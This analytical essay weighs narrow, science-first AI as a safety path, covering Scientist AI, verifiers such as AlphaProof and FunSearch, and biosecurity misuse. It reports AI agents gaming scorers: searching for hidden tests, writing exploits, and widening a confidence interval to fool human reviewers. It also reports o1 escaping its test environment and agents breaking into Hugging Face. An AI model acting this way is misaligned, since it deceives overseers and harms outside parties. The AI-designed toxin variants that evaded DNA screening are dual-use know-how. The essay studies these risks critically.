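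Scientist AI addresses the problem of imitation by changing how the training data represents claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextualisation. If a web page says that a diet cures cancer, the training data records who made the claim and when. Whether the diet cures cancer is a separate statement, and the system must assign it a probability. A person's threat or plea becomes a fact about that person for the system to explain, and the system should not learn to produce threats and pleas itself. The paper specifies what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

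A rule called consequence invariance is meant to prevent training from rewarding a system for changing the world. Engineers train the system on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens because of its answers may influence that training run. They also may not choose between two versions by seeing which made better forecasts after release. The system may still predict what its answers would cause, but it never gets a better score for causing one thing rather than another.

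Some predictions make themselves true. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, depositors withdraw their money, and if it forecasts calm, they leave it there. Both forecasts would be accurate, so honesty alone does not determine which one to give, and the choice affects what happens. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or could not affect events. The 2026 paper leaves the choice to separate software with explicit criteria that people can audit. Both approaches are sensible, though auditing the criteria for a bank run sounds much easier than auditing them for every question a society might ask.

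The possibility of an inner optimiser is harder to rule out, and it is the subject of the 2026 paper's main theorem. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety filter has checked them, would carry more than a set level of risk of some serious harm. The bound is:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors were sorted into bands by training score, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the upper bound would be 1, so the theorem would not limit the risk at all.

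Bengio and colleagues have an attractive argument that R is tiny. A catastrophe would take many wrong answers that fit together and all understate the danger, and random errors would almost never have that pattern. But a random network would almost never predict protein structures either, and training finds networks that do. The argument for safety therefore depends mostly on C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, because training gives no direct signal in favour of dangerous predictors and any enrichment would have to be accidental.

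Whether that is right depends on what good prediction requires. If the easiest way to predict people and institutions is to build a general-purpose planner inside the network, training might favour networks that contain one simply because they predict better, and some of those networks might use the planner for other purposes. The paper argues that a harmful planner would still have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. It also concedes that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations. I don't see how to settle this without measuring C in real systems, and the theorem is useful mainly because it identifies C as the quantity to measure.

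The theorem also covers only the predictor. Its guarantee is relative to what the data reveal, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't show. It also excludes misuse, honest mistakes and any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The exclusion of agents matters because they are among the planned uses. *AI Safety* (2026) describes separate software that receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor forecasts the consequences. That software is still an agent, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even if the forecasts are good.

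Scientist AI is thus very different from AlphaFold. AlphaFold is safe in this respect because its knowledge and abilities are limited. A Scientist AI would know about everything, including how people build and switch off AI systems, and its safety would depend on a training method working as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this an architectural bet, which seems fair, and AlphaFold's record is not evidence that the method will work.

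### What experiments have tested

So far there is much more theory than testing. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate "core components" of the Scientist AI at scale. LawZero's published research list includes theory and some experiments on existing language models, but no test of a finished Scientist AI.

One of those experiments is relevant to the worry about hidden goals. Researchers took language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters each. While a model processed one sentence of a text, they either blanked out some of its internal activity or added random noise to it. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence it had been processing when they did this. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.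 With examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

Engineers sometimes blank out activity in this way during training, so a model that notices it might be able to tell when it is being trained. A system with goals of its own could use that knowledge to behave well until release. The experiment doesn't show any model doing this, and it used ordinary models, not Scientist AIs. But it slightly weakens the assumption that a capable predictor would be ignorant of its own situation.

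There are also few tests of domain-limited training, and the clearest result looks discouraging at first. *SoSBench* (2025) tests whether language models comply with hazardous requests in six scientific fields. It compared general models with models specialised in a science and found that the specialised models were no safer. BioMistral-7B-SLERP, a biology model, had the highest rate of harmful responses of any model tested. *SoSBench* suggests that further training on specialist text can erode a model's existing safety training, and that later safety training is often not enough to restore it.

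This result is about misuse, since the test measures whether a model helps someone who asks for something dangerous, not whether it would escape human control. It also concerns a particular way of specialising. BioMistral's developers added biology to a general language model without removing its other knowledge, whereas AlphaFold never had such general knowledge. Calling both "narrow scientific AI" hides the difference that matters here, and a company could easily benefit from the confusion.

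A developer might instead leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that selecting training data can limit dangerous capabilities, since a model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology. It also reports that filtering the huge datasets used for general models is expensive, that filters make mistakes, and that filtering can lower the quality of the remaining data. AlphaFold's engineers avoided these problems because they started with a collection of proteins rather than data from the internet.

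### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if all of the above is right, narrow tools could still fail as a strategy if the people who own them keep making them more autonomous. This is the central claim of Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent, so a world of tools would be unstable.

The market argument begins with the limit that a person places on the speed of a process. If the person accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. In general, if the person accounts for a fraction h of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. The incentive to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose the software and the person each take 50 minutes. Removing the person cuts the total from 100 minutes to 50. If better software takes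 one minute, removing the person cuts the total from 51 minutes to one.

The person may eventually also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans and computers play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, humans mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

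The argument about intelligence is more original. An agent can always report its answer without acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It will often be better, since it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that adapts as results come in may reach an answer with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need.

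This shows that the best agent can match the best tool, but not that an agent is the most efficient way to get a good result. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. He also defines action very broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on, a technique called attention that AlphaFold 2 uses heavily. Such choices make a system more capable without giving it any power over the outside world, and the choices that matter for control are the ones that affect that world.

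Developments since 2012 have favored Gwern's position on general systems. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recalls Karnofsky's view that tool AGI should be "our default picture" of how AGI would work. Language models began as something like tools, but developers then worked to make them act as agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* attributes this to customer demand for agents. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

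AlphaFold, by contrast, seems to have become somewhat broader but no more autonomous. Its third version, released in 2024, can also model DNA, RNA and potential drugs, but Scientific American describes no version that acts on its own. I think it remained a tool because a protein structure is useful as it stands, and because the slow part of the work afterwards is in the laboratory, where faster decisions save little time when cells take days to grow. AlphaFold is only one system, but it suggests that the pressure Gwern describes varies a great deal with the job.

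Drexler thinks people can resist the pressure when it comes to strategic decisions. He argues that competition gives them little incentive to hand those decisions to AI systems, and that monitoring can sit outside the fast inner loop of research without slowing it down. A company could automate ten thousand routine choices a day and still have people decide each month what to aim for. Firms manage their employees in roughly this way, but the arrangement is less reassuring if the routine choices include writing and running software, because a great deal can go wrong within a month.

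Aguirre wants governments to put hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with limits built into the chips, rather than rely on restraint. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, breadth and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they weren't careless. More limited systems would have a safe harbour from that liability. In effect, this accepts that agents have a commercial advantage and tries to remove it through the added cost. The proposal fits the distinctions in this section better than a simple rule against agents would, because it would leave AlphaZero alone.

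*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tools that plan well will make later agents more dangerous, because the agents, not just the tools' owners, will be able to use them. It even considers speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before the tools get too good, which seems desperate. The worry applies mostly to general planning ability. An agent with access to AlphaFold can predict protein structures, which is a real capability but doesn't help it avoid being switched off.

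In science, the pressure Gwern describes seems likely to affect the choice of experiments first. A laboratory with a good predictor and a robot will want software that picks the next compound, tests it and learns from the result. Such software is an agent, but it can still be narrow. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that operates a drug-discovery robot as one whose knowledge and actions developers could restrict to the domain. That system would be more like AlphaZero than a chatbot. The laboratory could instead use a general language model, which can also read the literature, write the code and order the chemicals. This would often be more convenient, but the laboratory would lose the protection that narrowness provided.

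## What it means for a result to be checkable

A laboratory that replaces narrow software with a general language model can still test the model's output. People who consider science-first AGI the safer path rely heavily on this. They argue that how the system reached an answer matters much less if someone can show that the answer is right.

A result is checkable if people can establish whether it is correct using a test that is independent of the system that produced it. The verifier is the procedure that carries out the test. AlphaFold's confidence score is useful but is not an independent test, because it comes from the same network as the predicted structure and a fault in the network could affect both. A measurement of the real protein is independent of the network.

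### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Time per check | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Usually seconds or minutes | A statement that differs from what people meant |
| Program that scores a solution | How well the solution does on chosen inputs | Often seconds or minutes | Bugs, or a score that differs from the real aim |
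| Blind prediction contest | Agreement with measurements the entrants had not seen | Months | Too few cases, imprecise measurements |
| Laboratory or clinical test | What happened in these cells or these patients | Days to years | Chance, small samples, unusual conditions |

The table ranks tests from most to least reliable at rejecting a wrong answer to a correctly posed question. Tests lower in the table are generally closer to what people want from scientific AI. A proof checker is almost infallible about theorems, but finding out whether a drug works takes a clinical trial, which lasts years and can give the wrong answer. At the conventional 5% threshold, about one in 20 trials of a drug with no effect will find a difference anyway, and about half of those differences will favour the drug.

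The speed of a check matters because AI systems produce so many candidates. A company can't put a million molecules through clinical trials, so it has to choose a few with a faster test. That test is usually another prediction, and its errors affect what the laboratory spends its time on.

### CASP as a blind test

Biologists set up the protein structure prediction contest CASP because they had stopped trusting one another's results. In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting structures, but their methods did much worse in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the answer. In 1994, John Moult and other scientists responded with a double-blind contest, in which entrants predict unreleased structures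 and assessors know the entrants only by number.

The main score, GDT-TS, compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its position in the experiment. The assessors calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four percentages. For example, 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% would give a score of 85. A score of about 20 means the model is largely random, and a score above 95 means it is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

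This was so far ahead of everyone else that the assessors wondered about fraud. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could test this with a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. They had held X-ray data on it for almost ten years but had failed to turn the data into a structure. X-ray measurements of a crystal lose part of the information needed to do this, but a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply it. They entered the protein as a target, and with AlphaFold 2's models they readily solved the structure. The other entrants' models had roughly the right overall shape but were too inaccurate in detail to be much help. Cheating on this target was hardly possible, because nobody had solved the structure before.

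When predictions are about as accurate as the measurements used to check them, a disagreement between the two no longer shows which is wrong. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, which drew over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. Scores for single proteins had barely moved since 2022, probably because most predictions already matched experiment to within experimental uncertainty. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to the experimental structures.

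Success in one category is also weak evidence of success in the next. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions for complexes of several proteins could still improve, and that scores were poor for three of the eight complexes in which an antibody or similar molecule binds to its target. For RNA, a relative of DNA, almost all the predictions were inaccurate unless a related structure was already known. They think this is most likely because there are far fewer known RNA structures to train on. Someone who concluded in 2020, from an excellent test, that AI could predict biological structures in general would have been badly wrong about RNA.

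### FunSearch

CASP checked AlphaFold after its engineers had finished training it. DeepMind has also built systems that run a verifier thousands or millions of times while searching for an answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch. It pairs a language model, which often produces plausible nonsense, with a program that scores whatever the model writes.

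Their main test was the cap set problem. Take all strings of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6. FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a large cap set, as follows:

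1. The researchers write a scoring program and a skeleton solution. The skeleton considers the strings in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model only has to write the function that sets the priorities, which at the start gives every string a priority of zero.
2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of this function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and asks the language model for a better version.
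3. Other computers run the new version and measure the cap set it builds. They discard it if it breaks the rules, takes too long or uses too much memory.
4. FunSearch stores the surviving versions and repeats the process. It keeps several separate populations of programs and from time to time replaces the worst half with copies from the best, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. Anyone can check this by going through all 130,816 pairs of strings in the set. Each pair determines exactly one third string that would complete a line, and that string must not be in the set. A laptop can do this almost instantly, and the quality of the other programs the model wrote doesn't affect the check.

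FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow. The largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians had shown that C is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower figure to 2.2184. The verifier could confirm each step, but it took researchers reading the winning program to notice that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, which raised the figure to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the figure is still far below 2.756.

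For some problems, the score measures what people want only indirectly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to write rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a standard rule used 3.79% more. The size of a cap set is itself the goal, but the bin-packing score shows only how well the rule handled those simulated items. A warehouse with a different mix of items would have to test the rule again.

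FunSearch works best when the verifier is fast and gives partial credit, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs improving. The researchers said theorem proving was outside its scope because it is unclear how to usefully score an unfinished proof.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to train a system on proofs. The system, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Users build a proof from commands called tactics, each of which simplifies what remains to be proved or splits it into smaller parts. A small core program called the kernel then checks the whole proof.

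AlphaProof's neural network reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search adapted from AlphaZero tries the more promising tactics in Lean, which carries them out or rejects them. The search continues until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time. The engineers discard the failed attempts and train the network on the proofs it finds, with a penalty of one point per tactic to encourage short proofs.

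Training AlphaProof took far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team used a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Bad translations did no harm, since AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting mathematical statements. For each very hard problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying the original again.

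In 2024 the team applied AlphaProof to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five human contestants had solved. Each took two to three days of computing, far longer than contestants get. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which shows that a verifier able to reject every bad proof does not guarantee that a system will find a good one.

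Other developers have since gone further. Two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), which surveys such agents and proposes a new one. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have also each written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

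### When most of the passes are false

Suppose that a system produces a million candidate solutions, of which one in 100,000 is good. A verifier passes every good candidate and wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000. That sounds like an accurate test, but the results are terrible:

- good candidates that pass: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10
- bad candidates that pass: 999,990 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,000
- share of passes that are genuine: 10/1,010 ≈ 1%

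The share of passes that are genuine depends on how the verifier's error rate compares with how rare good candidates are. For half the passes to be genuine, the verifier can wrongly pass only about one bad candidate in 100,000. For 99%, the limit is about one in ten million. Generating more candidates doesn't raise this share, because false passes increase in proportion to true ones.

A second test with the same error rate would cut the 1,000 false passes to about one, as long as its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Drug discovery ought to work roughly this way, with a quick prediction followed by an experiment. But two computer models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, so the second could leave most of the false passes in place. The laboratory would then have to run about a hundred experiments for each good candidate.

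A near-perfect proof checker removes the problem. At the Olympiad, some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so AlphaProof's team had Gemini guess 500 answers to each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. If nearly all the guesses were wrong, about 5, 10 and 465 wrong ones remained. A surviving guess could still be wrong, but once AlphaProof had a complete proof of one, the number of wrong guesses no longer mattered.

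### Gaming the verifier

The calculation assumes the verifier makes mistakes at random. A search can make the problem much worse, because it favors whatever passes. FunSearch puts its highest-scoring programs into later prompts. If a bug in the scoring program gave some useless program an enormous score, FunSearch would keep producing variations on it. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend.

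AlphaProof's engineers had to guard against this even with Lean. The language has a keyword, "sorry", that lets a mathematician leave a gap in a proof to fill later. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs could have written "sorry" every time, so the team's software rejected any tactic that used it. The software also needed its own placeholder to set aside unfinished parts of a proof, and the engineers limited where that placeholder was visible. They also ran each finished proof through the standard version of Lean and checked that it relied only on Lean's three commonly accepted axioms. Given these precautions, I think it is reasonable to treat AlphaProof's proofs as correct.

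Most work that people give to AI agents has a much weaker verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. For example, agents searched for hidden test cases and wrote exploits that modified themselves. The figure is second-hand, so it deserves caution. If it is about right, roughly one success in six on the longest tasks was a false pass that a developer looking only at the scores would have counted as real.

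Human reviewers can be fooled too. The same summary describes a case from an Anthropic document about one of its models. An agent that had cheated on a problem widened a confidence interval (the range within which the true value probably lies) so that its solution would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. Of 44 incidents METR analysed, about 25 involved deception, and in five of those the agent's actions could have fooled users even on a closer look. Human review is therefore not always an independent test, because an agent that knows about people can adjust its answer to suit them.

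In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) linked the attack to the agents' interest in how the scorer worked.

An automatic scorer can give an agent a reason to do something dangerous. This risk is small for AlphaProof, whose only actions are Lean tactics. It becomes serious when the agent can also run programs, use a network and look for the computer that holds the scorer. The safer-path argument usually treats checking as protection against a system's faults, but when the system is a capable general agent, the verifier also needs to be protected from it.

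### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the one people cared about. A small detail can make the two statements differ. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, and someone who forgets this while translating a problem may write a statement that is false or trivial.

Hubert and colleagues tested their translation system on 50 representative Olympiad problems. It translated 60% of them correctly (81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics), even after the software had compared several attempts and run automatic checks on them. A user who gave the system an Olympiad problem in English might therefore receive a correct proof of a different statement.

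Human experts make such errors too. The team found mistakes in miniF2F, a public collection of problems used to compare proof systems. Some of the Lean statements were false. Others had contradictory assumptions, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a system could prove them without doing the intended mathematics. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand, and for the whole first day they were unable to translate one of the combinatorics problems.

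Mathematicians can compare a short statement with what they meant, which is far easier than checking a long proof. In medicine, the hard part is writing a testable statement that captures the goal. A company can test whether a drug binds strongly to a protein, but patients want to be healthier. The company could add tests for toxicity, absorption and so on, but no list of such tests can show that the drug makes people healthier, so clinical trials are needed.

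### Which risks checking reduces

Checking mainly reduces the risk that people act on a wrong answer. FunSearch's language model could write any number of faulty programs without putting a false cap set into the result. A strong verifier also makes it harder for a system to persuade people of something false. Lean, for example, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how well it reads. Outsiders can also repeat the check, so they don't need to trust a company with a commercial interest in the result.

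These are real benefits, but they apply to the output and not to how the system produced it. Lean would accept the same proof whether it came from AlphaProof or from an agent that had stolen the computing power to find it. To know which had happened, someone would have to restrict what the agent could do and keep records that it couldn't alter. This matters more as provers become more general. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems, as trained to use other software while it works. Its proofs are as checkable as AlphaProof's, but checking them doesn't reveal how much access its developers have given it.

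Checking a result also does not remove the risk that someone will use a correct answer to do harm. The more accurately a test shows which molecules bind to a protein, the more useful it is to someone looking for poisons.

Developers also use verifiers to make general models more capable. Hubert and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has greatly improved the reasoning of language models, especially in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check. A proof checker that catches mathematicians' errors can also reliably mark a general model's answers to millions of practice problems. So a laboratory that chooses checkable problems may still be building general systems, and its verifiers may help it build AGI sooner.

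## How narrow scientific systems can be misused

None of the protections described so far does much to stop a user who means harm. In misuse, unlike loss of control, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants something bad. Much of what helps people cure diseases is dual use, meaning that it can also serve harmful ends.

Narrowness mainly reduces the risk of losing control of a system. AlphaFold's lack of information about people reduces that risk, but a malicious user already knows about people and can act in the world, so he needs software only for the part he can't do himself. Narrowness also limits misuse somewhat because a narrow tool does one step of a long job and usually takes a specialist to run, though how much this helps depends on which step the tool does.

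### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, had to prepare a conference talk on how people might misuse such software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* identifies the conference as Spiez Convergence, which meets in Switzerland every two years to assess research that might threaten national security. The company's researchers began with a thought experiment, then carried it out by adjusting their molecule generator to favour toxic compounds. Tech Brew (2022) reports that the generator was producing deadly designs in under six hours.

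The generator was narrow, had no goals of its own and did what its users intended. Drug companies need software that can distinguish toxic molecules from harmless ones, and a poisoner can use the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge would make the software worse at finding drugs.

This is weaker evidence about actual attacks. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, describes the result as a computational proof. Someone would still have to make the chemical, and the software's predictions about its effects could be wrong. The people who ran the test were also experts using their own system. An attacker with similar skills might well prefer a poison that already exists. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind's account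 of its own safety assessment, reports that some biosecurity practitioners make this point about AI-designed toxins and pathogens.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI design for a protein is a string of letters. To make the protein, a laboratory typically orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist manufacturer. Screening software checks these orders for sequences that could produce something dangerous.

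In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that someone could use protein-design software to get a known toxin past biosecurity screening. Such software can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to paraphrasing a sentence. Horvitz's team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and tested four screening programs on them.

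The programs caught nearly all the original proteins but were unreliable on the redesigned ones. In tests of two major companies' screening, up to 100% of the variants of the toxin ricin escaped detection, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The team kept the problem confidential while it worked with the screening developers on a fix. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had rated more likely to work. The improvement was clearly large, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a worst case for one toxin and the second is an average that leaves out the less plausible designs.

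The team did all this on computers, so nobody knew whether the variants would have been harmful. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) followed up in the laboratory with harmless stand-ins. It found that current design software could not reliably produce proteins that both kept working and avoided detection, and that testing such designs takes a lot of time, skill and money. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) retested the screening programs and found that patched or upgraded versions remained largely effective, but warned that better design software could make them ineffective.

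Outside scientists disagree about how much to worry. In heise online's *Study*, Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig objects that the researchers had only predicted the danger by computer, and that an attacker would still need great expertise. Gunnar Schröder of Forschungszentrum Jülich thinks the risk has increased significantly, because far more scientists can now use the technology than a few years ago. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. His remark is reassuring about people's intentions, but it also means that few real attackers have tested the screens.

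Screening happens when a design is turned into a physical thing, so it applies whether the design came from a person, a successor to AlphaFold or a chatbot. The safety of a narrow design tool therefore depends partly on companies that had no part in building it.

### How DeepMind released its biology models

DeepMind began studying AlphaFold's effects on biosecurity in 2020 and consulted outside experts before it released AlphaFold 2. By the launch of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it had consulted more than 50 people about successive models, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Griffin and colleagues say the people consulted worked in fields ranging from virology to national security. An internal team also assessed the model's likely benefits and harms, and a company safety council reviewed the assessment. John Jumper told Fortune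 (2024) that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk of helping someone make a bioweapon.

Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure predictors. They stress that AlphaFold predicts structures and does not design new molecules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* draws a similar distinction between AlphaFold, which mainly makes existing biology easier to understand, and models that generate new sequences, which pose more direct problems for screening. It puts models that can design complex genetic systems in a third category.

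The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on comparing a new model with the best one already available. If every developer does this, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. AlphaFold 2 was part of the baseline for AlphaFold 3. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold's breakthrough supported progress in protein design, so AlphaFold's effect on risk includes some of the risk from what others built afterwards.

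At first, outside researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, where DeepMind planned a limited trial of screening users' requests. Many researchers protested about the lack of access. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs said they were working to give academics the full model within six months, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. In November 2024 they released the code and the weights (the values the network learned in training) for non-commercial use by universities and similar organisations, The Decoder reported in *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Researchers must request the weights from Google, which grants them "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to reply within two or three business days, according to its *AlphaFold 3* request form.

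The limits on access to AlphaFold 3 are not strong evidence of caution. DeepMind had already judged the model safe to release, and the technology news site VentureBeat pointed to Isomorphic Labs' commercial interest in drug development as another reason to limit access. DeepMind's release of AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, is a clearer example of caution. According to an opinion piece published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, DeepMind shared the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses, after an outside biosafety expert had helped assess the decision. The piece argues that the much tighter restrictions on AlphaFold 3 did not follow this precedent.

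Whatever the motive, access terms affect misuse. DeepMind can change or close a website, and a request form at least lets it turn people away. It has much less control once a model's weights are on other people's computers. But DeepMind controls only its own models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

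### Experts, novices and chatbots

The usual reason for worrying more about general models is that more people can use them. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models could make existing capabilities available to more people, while specialised design tools could increase the maximum harm a skilled group can do. He calls most of these risks speculative, but the distinction is useful because the two effects multiply each other.

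Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots tripled the number of people able to carry out an attack and design tools tripled the damage each attack could do. Either change alone would triple the expected harm. Together they would multiply it by nine, if the new attackers could also use the design tools.

Some historical evidence suggests that a lack of knowledge is a barrier to making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them in the 1990s and failed, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have corrected some of the scientist's mistakes. But laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling a pipette, and a chatbot may be little help with those.

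Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous requests) turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them the techniques.

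Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

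The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because developers have since released more capable models. It also didn't measure how much a language model helps an expert, who already has the practical skills and may only need an answer to one difficult question.

### When a general model runs the specialised tools

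Griffin and colleagues note that people need scientific expertise to use narrow biology models effectively. This keeps Sandbrink's two effects separate, because most of the people whom chatbots help can't use the design tools. A general model that can operate those tools would weaken this separation. It could choose the right program, prepare the input, run the program and explain the result to someone who had never heard of the program.

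Sandbrink anticipated this in 2023, and also suggested that language models might eventually surpass the specialised tools at biological design. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that the riskiest future systems may simply link ordinary steps, such as searching, designing and troubleshooting, so reviewers need to examine the whole chain. If so, DeepMind's comparison of AlphaFold 3 with other structure predictors leaves out the important question of what a capable agent could do with AlphaFold 3 and a hundred other programs.

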